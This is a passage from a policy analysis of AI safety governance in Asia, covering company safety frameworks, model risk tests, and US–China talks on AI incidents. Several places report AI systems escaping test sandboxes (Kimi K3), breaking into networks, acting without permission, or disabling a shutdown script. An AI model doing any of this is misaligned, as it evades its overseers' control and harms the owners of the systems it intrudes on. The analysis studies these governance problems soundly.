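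Haggard and McKinney are less convincing about Japan. Its institute may develop useful tests, especially for models working in Japanese, and other countries could adopt them. But under Japan's law, the government can do little if a developer refuses to cooperate. Haggard and McKinney also focus on South Korea and Japan and leave out Vietnam, whose law has clearer duties to report incidents and stronger powers to suspend a system. Vietnam's law may be hard to apply, since many details depend on further rules and the ministry will need enough skilled inspectors.

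South Korea's ministry will soon have to decide whether to start enforcing the country's AI law. The grace period could end on 22 January 2027, but the revised guidelines on high-impact AI may not be ready until the middle of that year. That would make it easy for the ministry to justify extending the grace period, which officials have said they might do, depending on international standards and market conditions.

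## What firms promise and what tests find

None of the seven countries requires developers to let outsiders test a model for dangerous capabilities before launch, so companies decide most precautions against catastrophe themselves. Several Asian developers have made public promises about severe risks. Governments, a Chinese think tank and two non-profits have tested their models or graded the companies.

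### Promises and published frameworks

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Companies could choose their own thresholds, and the commitments did not provide for an inspector. The Asian signatories were Samsung, Naver, Z.ai and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Chinese start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI signed later.

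METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve published policies, of which only Naver's and G42's are from Asian companies. Samsung is not among the twelve. Naver plans to assess its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold. Z.ai still had no published framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

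Z.ai also promised to hold back a model if it could not keep the risks within limits, but that promise is hard to judge without a framework. The company delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026. It had never published its limits, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model was within them at release.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, signed separate commitments from China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about how their models work, and support safety research. The commitments do not set capability thresholds or require outside audits. Alibaba and Z.ai have safety teams, but one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the Chinese companies' signed commitments "generic".

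In 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published China's most detailed safety framework. It covers seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses a "red line", the developer should suspend development or release. The framework is more specific than the industry commitments, but commercial developers don't have to use it.

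A published safety framework does not guarantee much. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published one, more than twice as many as a year earlier. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks against standard practice in risk management, and the median score was about 18%. A company that copied the best practice of every other company would have scored 54%. Many commitments were too vague for outsiders to tell whether the companies had kept them.

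### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor compares models from 15 developers on cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. It gives each model a Risk Index, which rises with the model's dangerous capabilities and falls as its safeguards improve. A weak model with poor safeguards can therefore get the same score as a strong model with good ones.

*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises the first report, which covered models released in the year to autumn 2025. The highest Risk Index of any model rose 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. These figures track the riskiest model in each area, so they do not show that the typical model became more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models were among the most capable but had consistently low scores,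 which suggests that their safeguards kept the scores low. Scores for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early in the year and then fell, at least for cyberattacks.

In its report on the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of its risk monitor in Shanghai on 19 July. By 12 August it had reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that rise may come from changes to the monitor, so it is weaker evidence of growing danger than a rise on unchanged tests would be.

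Concordia AI does not sell models, which makes it more independent than a developer testing its own products. But its business is AI safety and it helped write the Shanghai framework, so it has some interest in people taking these risks seriously.

### CAICT's tests

In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, released an assessment of 15 open-weight models that write code: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. CAICT tested for accidental faults as well as misuse. It rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

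*AI Safety in China* reports that when testers made technically simple requests for attack code, the models produced functional code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used more advanced tricks, and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

These tests measure what a model will help with, so they test its safeguards more than its maximum skill. They also cover a danger that China's filing rules largely ignore. But the tested models are now old, and CAICT has published most of its results without naming the models, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Customers cannot use those unnamed results to avoid unsafe models or reward safe ones.

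CAICT's regular public benchmark has also become narrower. The first version, in April 2024, included questions about whether a model sought power or was hostile to humanity. The update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination, in which a model invents facts. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that all 15 models in a later set of results hallucinated more than 10% of the time. Hallucination rates are a useful measure of reliability but reveal little about catastrophic risk.

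For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. CAICT has reasons to be both strict and lenient. Its ministry is responsible for AI ethics reviews but also promotes the industry, and CAICT relies on companies to volunteer. It also helps organise the industry's safety commitments.

China has no obvious state alternative to CAICT for this work. It set up a network of research institutions in February 2025 as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. But the network mainly represents China abroad and did not appear to be organised to test models itself (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*).

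### The American and British tests of Kimi K3

In the simulated network attack that the British and American institutes reported on in July 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, compared with step 17 for Kimi K3. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the whole attack. The two most reliable models completed it in six and seven of ten attempts, compared with one for Kimi K3.

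The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and measured how far each model got in exploiting them. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious result, whereas the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. UK AISI and CAISI based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber skill on this benchmark alone, so that estimate is less certain than their estimates for other models.

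Kimi K3's failure to refuse these tasks is a weakness, but UK AISI has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested. Kimi K3 also escaped a British test environment meant to isolate it, though the OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) records no resulting harm. Moonshot did not respond to Reuters' questions about the matter, according to The Standard.

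Both testers belong to governments that compete with China, and the American one is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs export controls. So it would be useful for other testers to repeat the work, which anyone with enough hardware can do now that the weights are public.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades companies rather than models. For its July 2026 index, seven outside experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator counted. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

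Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01) and Meta (1.32). Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba's cloud division 0.87, both a D-. The American company xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and the French company Mistral (0.33) all failed. The index does not cover Moonshot, ByteDance or any company from South Korea or Japan.

The three Chinese companies all got an F for risk assessment, because they had published little or nothing about tests for dangerous capabilities. They did better in the current harms category, which covers privacy, safety benchmarks and past incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C- there, ahead of Meta and xAI. The reviewers praised Alibaba for being more open than its Chinese rivals about its models' tendency to misbehave, and for dealing properly with an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission.

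These grades measure disclosure as much as safety. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell a company with poor practices from one that doesn't disclose good ones. It sent the companies a survey to fill some of the gaps. Z.ai answered, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute also gave its reviewers background on Chinese regulation so they wouldn't judge Chinese companies only by Western disclosure habits.

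Some indicators also reflect the institute's own aims. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a statement it organised in October 2025 that opposed developing superintelligence for now. These are only two of 37 indicators, so they cannot explain a gap as wide as the one between Anthropic and DeepSeek. The Future of Life Institute (2026) says it wants the index to create reputational pressure that offsets the commercial pressure to neglect safety.

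### Why firms differ

The main Asian developers differ in several ways that could affect how much they do about safety:

| Developer | Ownership | Strongest models | Published safety framework | Future of Life Institute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Listed | Open | No | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | Listed | Sometimes open | No | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | Private | Open | No | 0.47 |
| Moonshot | Private | Open | None found in 2025 | Not graded |
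| ByteDance | Private | Closed | Not among METR's twelve | Not graded |
| Naver | Listed | Mostly closed | Yes | Not graded |

The entry for Moonshot comes from the AI Agent Index's *Kimi OK Computer*, a profile of one of the company's AI agents.

The evidence that a stock market listing leads AI companies to do more on safety is mixed. Listed companies have to disclose more to investors, and the two listed Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba, scored higher than DeepSeek. But Z.ai made its Seoul promise well before it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its grade fell from D to D- in the first index after the listing. Alibaba has been listed for years and did not answer the survey.

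Open release could also affect safety. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst in a comparison of how leading models behave as autonomous agents. Developers that publish weights give up the chance to monitor users, so they have more reason to make the model safe before release.

Moonshot did some of this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training text and practice tasks but kept general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without these precautions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It failed twice as often as that version but was still better at hacking than its predecessor.

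This approach suits an open model because users cannot restore missing knowledge just by training the model to stop refusing. They would have to teach it the skills, which is probably harder. Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That limit rises whenever a rival releases a better hacking model, so Moonshot could stay within it while releasing more dangerous models, as long as rivals reached that level first.

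Chinese developers say that a shortage of chips leaves them less computing power for safety tests. This may explain why they run few tests that need a lot of it, but not why they publish so little. The reviewers asked all three Chinese companies for a safety framework and a policy to protect whistleblowers, which take hardly any computing power. Having more chips doesn't guarantee a good score either, since xAI had far more compute than DeepSeek and still failed the index.

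ByteDance has more money than most of its Chinese rivals and is now spending some of it on safety. In October 2026 its AI research group, Seed, announced a separate department for alignment (making models do what people intend) and preparedness for severe risks. According to Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门*, the department is reportedly the first of its kind at a Chinese frontier laboratory, and its head, Yan Lin, answers directly to the head of Seed. The department takes over Seed's existing responsible-AI team and will work on AI agents and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

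Seed is hiring ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose and has promised the department computing resources comparable to those of its model-building teams, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. It also plans to work with outside testers. The computing resources will matter more than the new name if ByteDance provides them. The department has not yet published any results. It is separate from the "AI data and safety" department described in TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), which mainly collects and cleans training data.

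Seed makes a commercial argument for safety, saying that it determines whether a model can be used on a large scale. Foreign businesses may want evidence that an AI agent will stay within its permissions. But Z.ai and Alibaba already sell abroad, and neither had published independent tests of dangerous capabilities by June 2026, so their customers apparently did not insist on them.

**Government pressure** fits the timing best. In September, China's internet regulator and national standards committee both drew attention to models escaping their test environments. News of ByteDance's department came on 13 October, and Moonshot's restrictions came about a week after China's draft export controls, which also target hacking tools. Moonshot must have started filtering data before the draft came out, so the draft cannot have been the original reason. The foreign tests of Kimi K3 may also have influenced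 Moonshot.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that the Chinese companies' grades largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. One reviewer called leaving safety to the government "complete passivity". If the reviewers are right, the companies could improve quickly once Beijing requires tests for dangerous capabilities.

### Has competition lowered safety effort?

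The clearest evidence that competition has weakened safety commitments comes from American companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some companies' policies now make their precautions depend on what competitors do, as race models predict. Anthropic, for example, replaced a commitment to pause with a promise to consider pausing, taking its rivals into account.

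The 2013 race model predicts the least caution when rivals are closest, yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compete closely at the frontier and have the three best grades. DeepSeek, which was outside the top ten when the institute chose its companies, scored much lower. This does not show that competition improves safety, because the American leaders also have more money and more dangerous models to worry about, and they updated their frameworks as deadlines in American and European law approached.

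Events in China do not fit a simple race to the bottom either. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, less than a month after Kimi K3 had overtaken its previous model. Moonshot gave up some of its model's hacking skill in October, when Chinese and American developers were releasing new models every few weeks. But neither precaution put the firm at much of a disadvantage, because the delay was short and a model that is worse at hacking but just as good at ordinary coding loses few customers. Competition may leave room for small precautions like these while ruling out ones that would set a firm back further.

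Concordia AI found that misuse safeguards improved while loss-of-control safety stagnated, which suggests the same conclusion. Developers faced the same rivals in both areas, so competition alone cannot explain the difference. Governments and customers have focused more on misuse, which is also easier to test for. But loss of control may be a harder technical problem, in which case the same effort would produce less progress.

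There is too little evidence to separate these explanations. The Future of Life Institute graded only three Asian companies, which can be ranked in six ways, so a factor with no effect on safety has a one-in-six chance of matching their order exactly. With five such factors, the chance that at least one matches is about 60% if they are independent. But the factors overlap, since the companies that publish weights also tend to be Chinese, short of chips and subject to the same regulator.

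Better disclosure would help researchers more than another set of grades. To test whether competition reduces caution, they would need to know how long each company tested each model, how much compute it used and whether the results ever delayed a release. They could then check whether testing became shorter after a rival caught up. Z.ai's disclosure of a two-week delay is a rare case of a Chinese developer making even part of this information public.

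## US–China talks and regional agreements

A developer that slows down alone can lose to a rival, so the precautions that slow development most need agreement between governments. The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. The United States says they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Asian governments have also signed several regional agreements and joined groups led by the United States or China. Most of these agreements are short, and none is known to provide for inspections.

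### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, while several Chinese ministries and the internet regulator sent officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that Washington saw the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk, while Beijing treated them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had with climate talks. China also used the meeting to object to US restrictions on its AI industry. The talks made no meaningful progress, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

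Six months later, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The pledge does not forbid AI in the systems that detect an attack or advise commanders. An officer with a few minutes to act on a machine's warning would still formally decide, but might do little more than confirm the warning. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in Concordia AI's newsletter, he would rather have the two countries agree on detailed red lines and bring in Britain, France and Russia.

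The US and China did not formally discuss AI risks again until Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Afterwards the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals (Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to start a dialogue, but spoke of promoting AI's "development and governance" (The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*).

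Bessent's goal would restrict China more than the United States. Chinese developers publish many of their best models, so China would have to stop some of those releases if it made a serious promise to keep powerful models from criminals.

In July the two sides were still deciding who should attend the talks and what to discuss. China wanted technical rather than political talks, according to Quartz (2026). Around the start of September the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers read as a list of Beijing's conditions. In it, the broadcaster asked the United States to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and to show first that any rules applied to American companies too. American officials had meanwhile suggested that developers in both countries police themselves and share information about AI-directed cyberattacks, according to *The U.S.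 and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank.

### The September agreement

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who lead their countries' trade negotiations, met in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September. China's commerce ministry said they had agreed to start an AI dialogue within the trade talks and had already held its first session (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). Trump and Xi approved the results at their Washington summit later that week. They agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

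The two governments described these results in similar terms, with one odd difference:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
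| Terminology | Leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not among the listed results |

Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, kept to "AI" in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). When asked about the new term, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording and that countries could discuss the matter and seek consensus, according to Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制*. This reply did not confirm that Xi had agreed to the term.

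The White House evidently uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, but the word usually means a system far more capable than people. Read literally, the term "SI incident" would exclude an ordinary AI agent breaking into a hospital's network. This could matter in an emergency, when officials using a hotline should not have to work out what the term covers.

Neither government has published a definition of an incident. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asks in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. On 20 September, negotiators had discussed a system for reporting major incidents that affect national security, according to Zaobao. They had also agreed to discuss a protocol defining major AI dangers, including agents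 that nobody can control (ETTV America's *美中官員先會面* (2026)). The leaders' published results don't mention the national security threshold or the protocol.

Suppose an American developer's agents escape from a test and enter the network of a Chinese power company, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The incident channel could help only if several things happened quickly:

1. The developer notices the escape and tells the US government.
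2. American officials decide that the event qualifies and call the right office in Beijing.
3. They explain which network the agents entered, what they did there and whether anyone has stopped them.
4. Chinese officials compare this with the power company's own records before deciding whether they are under attack.

The first step depends on domestic rules about when companies must report, which the channel does not change. The third may require the United States to reveal something about how its most capable model breaks into networks. The fourth is the weakest, because a government that had launched a deliberate attack could also call and say it was an accident. Chinese investigators would need technical evidence, such as the agents' activity logs, and the two sides have not said whether they would share any.

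Even so, the channel would be better than none. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times, says it is unclear how else either government would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two countries also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

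The Center for American Progress had proposed five results for the September talks, and the governments fully adopted one, the emergency channel. They set a date for another meeting but did not announce the working group on slowing AI development that the think tank wanted the meeting to support. The published results contain no definition of a genuine security threat, no promise to publish research on controlling AI and no joint presidential statement about loss of control.

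Trump told reporters that the United States would not slow down. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he said. He put the American lead at a year or more, perhaps two, which is longer than most estimates. A president who overestimates the lead may find talks less threatening, but will also see less reason to make concessions.

### What happened in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). In the Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments also discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Comparing test methods is easier because neither country would have to change its law.

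Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also gives the Chinese account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry did not mention limits on military systems.

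The two accounts are compatible, but only the American one describes a military commitment. That commitment would go well beyond the 2024 pledge, which covers only nuclear weapons. Its effect depends on what counts as human involvement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. An attack by 500 drones would require one human decision under the first reading and 500 under the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

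Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At APEC, he had promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Trump apparently objects less to a deal with Xi than to multilateral rules.

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. The presidents discussed AI, and The Korea Times had expected their meeting to be the promised exchange. But UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, said the two sides had confirmed a separate session for the 27th, and five days after the summit Caixin's caption to Abiri's article still described the next round as due in November. Neither government appears to have announced by early December that Bessent and He had held the round or that the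 incident channel was working.

The two countries continued to compete during the talks. The American rule on renting chips abroad took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, so a dispute over chips or tariffs could easily interrupt it. In September the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months.

### Two offers to other countries

China and the United States are also competing to supply other countries with AI. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and it started a year later with 29 founding members. China wanted it to promote joint research and development, help countries with little AI capacity, and coordinate rules and standards.

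The most concrete benefit of membership so far is access to Chinese technology, as China's commerce ministry has promised to make exports to members easier under its planned export controls. Members may also hope for training, computing and models adapted to their needs, and China already offers its open models as a form of aid. Members also get a say in a new organisation before its rules are settled, an opportunity smaller countries rarely have in AI policy.

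The organisation's safety role is mostly potential. At the launch, Xi called for AI that is "always under human control" and expressed some openness to international cooperation on governing it, according to the Center for American Progress. The organisation could develop common tests or help members investigate incidents. But the 2025 proposal gave it no power to inspect developers or delay releases, and China, its sponsor, has no domestic rule requiring tests for dangerous capabilities.

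The American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025, works more like a sales campaign. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, applications and protection against hackers. The US Commerce Department selects packages, and other agencies can support them with loans, loan guarantees, studies and diplomacy. Foreign customers buy a package without joining anything or gaining a vote.

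The American package has better chips and models, while the Chinese offer has cheaper models that the customer can keep. Neither makes its benefits conditional on testing models for catastrophic risks. The American programme requires cybersecurity measures, which protect the buyer's system from attack but do not show whether the model could help someone attack others.

Trump may have made the American offer less attractive to governments in Southeast Asia and the Gulf, many of which want American companies to build data centres in their countries. On 20 November he said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, and he announced penalties for those that try. If he carries this out, American companies could still export equipment for others to operate, but governments would lose one of the main reasons to choose them as partners.

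The United States has a second initiative, Pax Silica, for countries that produce or finance the supply chain. Launched in December 2025, it aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy among partners the United States trusts. The Center for American Progress describes China's new organisation as Beijing's response to Pax Silica. Pax Silica mainly recruits countries with something to supply, while the Chinese organisation appeals more to countries that need technology, so the two are not close equivalents.

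### States that deal with both sides

India and the United Arab Emirates have joined groups on both sides. They belong to BRICS, which includes China and Russia and whose leaders called in July 2025 for global AI rules centred on the United Nations. They also joined the US-led Pax Silica, the Emirates in January 2026 and India in February.

India wants American chips and investment, but also to speak for developing countries that fear a few rich states will make all the rules. The United Arab Emirates needs American chips for its data centres but trades heavily with China. Neither country has to choose between the two groups as long as one offers supplies and the other mainly offers a political platform.

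Other countries hedge between the United States and China less formally. Singapore was among the first to sign the Pax Silica declaration, yet its national AI programme builds on Alibaba's models as well as Google's. Japan and South Korea also signed at the start, which suited them as suppliers and American allies.

This flexibility has limits. American pressure made Malaysia withdraw its announcement about DeepSeek and Huawei. A government can easily sign two statements about cooperation, but the November rule on chips makes it harder to promise the same data centre to both Chinese tenants and American suppliers.

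Belonging to both camps could help safety, because a government that both sides trust could pass on warnings or host joint tests. But it can also weaken both sides' rules, because if each power fears losing a partner to the other, neither has much reason to make safety tests a condition of membership.

### Regional and international texts

Asian states have more formal AI agreements than the US–China talks might suggest. These are the main ones, alongside China's new organisation:

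| Agreement | Members | Safety content | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN guide (2024) | The Association of Southeast Asian Nations, ten states at adoption | Risk assessment and human oversight for companies | None; voluntary |
| Network of safety institutes (2024) | Ten founders, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore | Joint tests and test methods | None; members choose what to join |
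| New Delhi declaration (February 2026) | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the US and China | Shared tools and benchmarks | None; voluntary |
| APEC Shenzhen Outlook (November 2026) | 21 economies, including the US, China and Taiwan | Data leaks, fraud and malicious use of AI | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (July 2026) | 29 founders | General aims on control and shared standards | None in the 2025 proposal |

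**The ASEAN guide** is written for companies that design or use AI. A company estimates how likely and how serious a harm would be, then decides how closely a person should supervise the system. A bank might let software sort customer emails by itself but have an employee approve its decisions on loans. The guide draws on Singapore's earlier framework. In 2025, ASEAN added advice on generative AI, including deepfakes, and agreed in October to set up a regional AI safety network.

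A voluntary guide suits a group whose members range in wealth from Singapore to Laos and usually decide by consensus. It gives officials in poorer countries a text they can adapt, and it gives companies working across the region one set of expectations instead of ten. But it does little to address dangers that no single company has a commercial reason to prevent. Vietnam wanted enforceable duties, so it had to write its own law.

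The summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was the largest of these gatherings. The United States and China both signed its declaration, although the United States had refused to sign the one at the previous summit, in Paris. The declaration mainly concerns access to AI and its economic benefits. On safety, it supports a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that countries can share. American and Indian developers, including Sarvam AI, also promised to publish more information about how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages. The promise on testing addresses a weakness of safety training done mostly in English.

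The United States and China showed that they can agree on a text when both signed, but this doesn't show that they accept any new restraint, because each could comply by carrying on as before. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected global governance of AI altogether at the summit.

APEC's leaders adopted their Shenzhen Outlook on 19 November. According to UDN's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026), they welcomed work under an existing APEC initiative on AI for 2026 to 2030 and encouraged members to deal with data leaks, online fraud and the malicious use of AI. Members can work on these serious problems without giving up any advantage. UDN's summary of the AI provisions does not mention loss of control or dangerous capabilities.

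Negotiators were still arguing over the text the night before. Taiwan's delegation said the main disputes were about concepts and names, including whether to write "AI" or "SI", but warned against seeing them only as a quarrel between the United States and China. APEC members often negotiate until the last moment. The host also replaced the usual title, "Declaration", with "Outlook", although Xinhua reported that the leaders had adopted a declaration. These disputes over basic terms suggest that members will find it hard to agree on when a model is too dangerous to release.

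China, Taiwan and the United States all take part in APEC, which is unusual because Taiwan cannot join organisations that admit only recognised states. Any plan to track AI processors from the factory onwards would need Taiwan's cooperation, so APEC could be a useful place to discuss one, even though its decisions are not binding.

### The institutes and China's counterpart

The network of AI safety institutes does the most technical work of the groups in the table. Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States founded it in San Francisco in November 2024. Members run the same tests in different languages or on different equipment and compare the results, as in the multilingual exercise that Singapore led. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name, which now refers to measurement, evaluation and science.

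Technical cooperation, unlike a declaration, can show that a test method is unreliable before a government bases a rule on it. For example, three institutes might test the same model and get three different results. However, the network's members do not have to act on what they find, and the network cannot obtain a closed model if its developer does not want to share it.

China is outside the network but presented its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), around the Paris summit in February 2025. The association connects existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the government think tank CAICT. This gives foreign institutes qualified people to talk to, but the association relies on its members for the laboratories and staff to test models.

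If the United States and China want to compare pre-release tests of AI models, they will have to decide whether CnAISDA or regulators should represent China. CnAISDA's experts can discuss methods more freely but cannot promise that a company will change anything. China's internet regulator can stop a chatbot's launch but has less experience with dangerous capabilities. On the American side, CAISI has the technical skill, but it is part of the Commerce Department, and Chinese developers may reasonably worry that a weakness they disclose to it will become grounds for a sanction.

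Unofficial talks can prepare some of this work. In November 2025, more than 30 American and Chinese participants met in Dubai for the 13th round of a series run with Tsinghua University. They worked through scenarios to compare how each side would rank risks and what each meant by "loss of control" (CISS, *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*, 2025). Official negotiators need this kind of shared vocabulary before they can write a protocol for incidents.

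### What sceptics and supporters expect

Sceptics suspect that Beijing uses safety talks to complain about export controls. They can cite the Geneva talks and CCTV's demand that Washington separate real threats from competition. China could classify any chip restriction as competition and then make its removal a condition for progress. Some American officials also fear that talk of slowing down would mainly slow the United States, which is ahead.

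Chinese experts are suspicious too. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warns that AI security should not become an excuse to restrict open models, cloud services or scientific exchange, and says China will not accept risk rules that the United States defines alone. Both sides' suspicions have some basis. Washington has justified its chip controls on national security grounds, and Chinese officials have complained about those controls at nearly every opportunity. But China can sincerely want both more chips and fewer rogue agents, so its complaints about chips don't prove bad faith on safety.

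Supporters reply that the two countries can benefit from talks without trusting each other. The Carnegie Endowment argues that a model can cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether its developer is in San Francisco or Shenzhen. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports former American officials as saying that talks also give Washington a better view of China's progress and weaknesses. China presumably learns about America in the same way, which gives each government a good reason to attend but also a reason to send delegates who disclose little.

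Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, argues that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack, and that both countries lose if one retaliates by mistake. Xiao considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommends narrow work on shared risks, for example on incident communication, joint exercises and test methods. Kyle Chan of Brookings also thinks an AI arms-control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times. One analysis in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* lists the creation of lasting institutions among the May summit's more profound but less noticed achievements.

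A simple comparison explains why incident reporting is a feasible first step, and also why it will miss a lot. Let R be what a government loses by reporting an incident, in embarrassment and secrets. Let p be the chance that the other side would otherwise notice the incident and mistake it for an attack, and M the damage that would follow. The government gains by reporting when

R < p·M.

If M is 20 times R, reporting is worthwhile once p is above 5%. An accidental intrusion into a foreign power grid could easily meet that condition. But if a model disables its own shutdown script in a laboratory, the other country will probably never know, so p is close to zero and the developer's government has no such reason to report it. Yet the laboratory incident may be the more useful warning about loss of control. The channel is therefore much better suited to preventing an accidental war than to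 sharing early evidence that AI is becoming hard to control.

### Why promises are hard to verify

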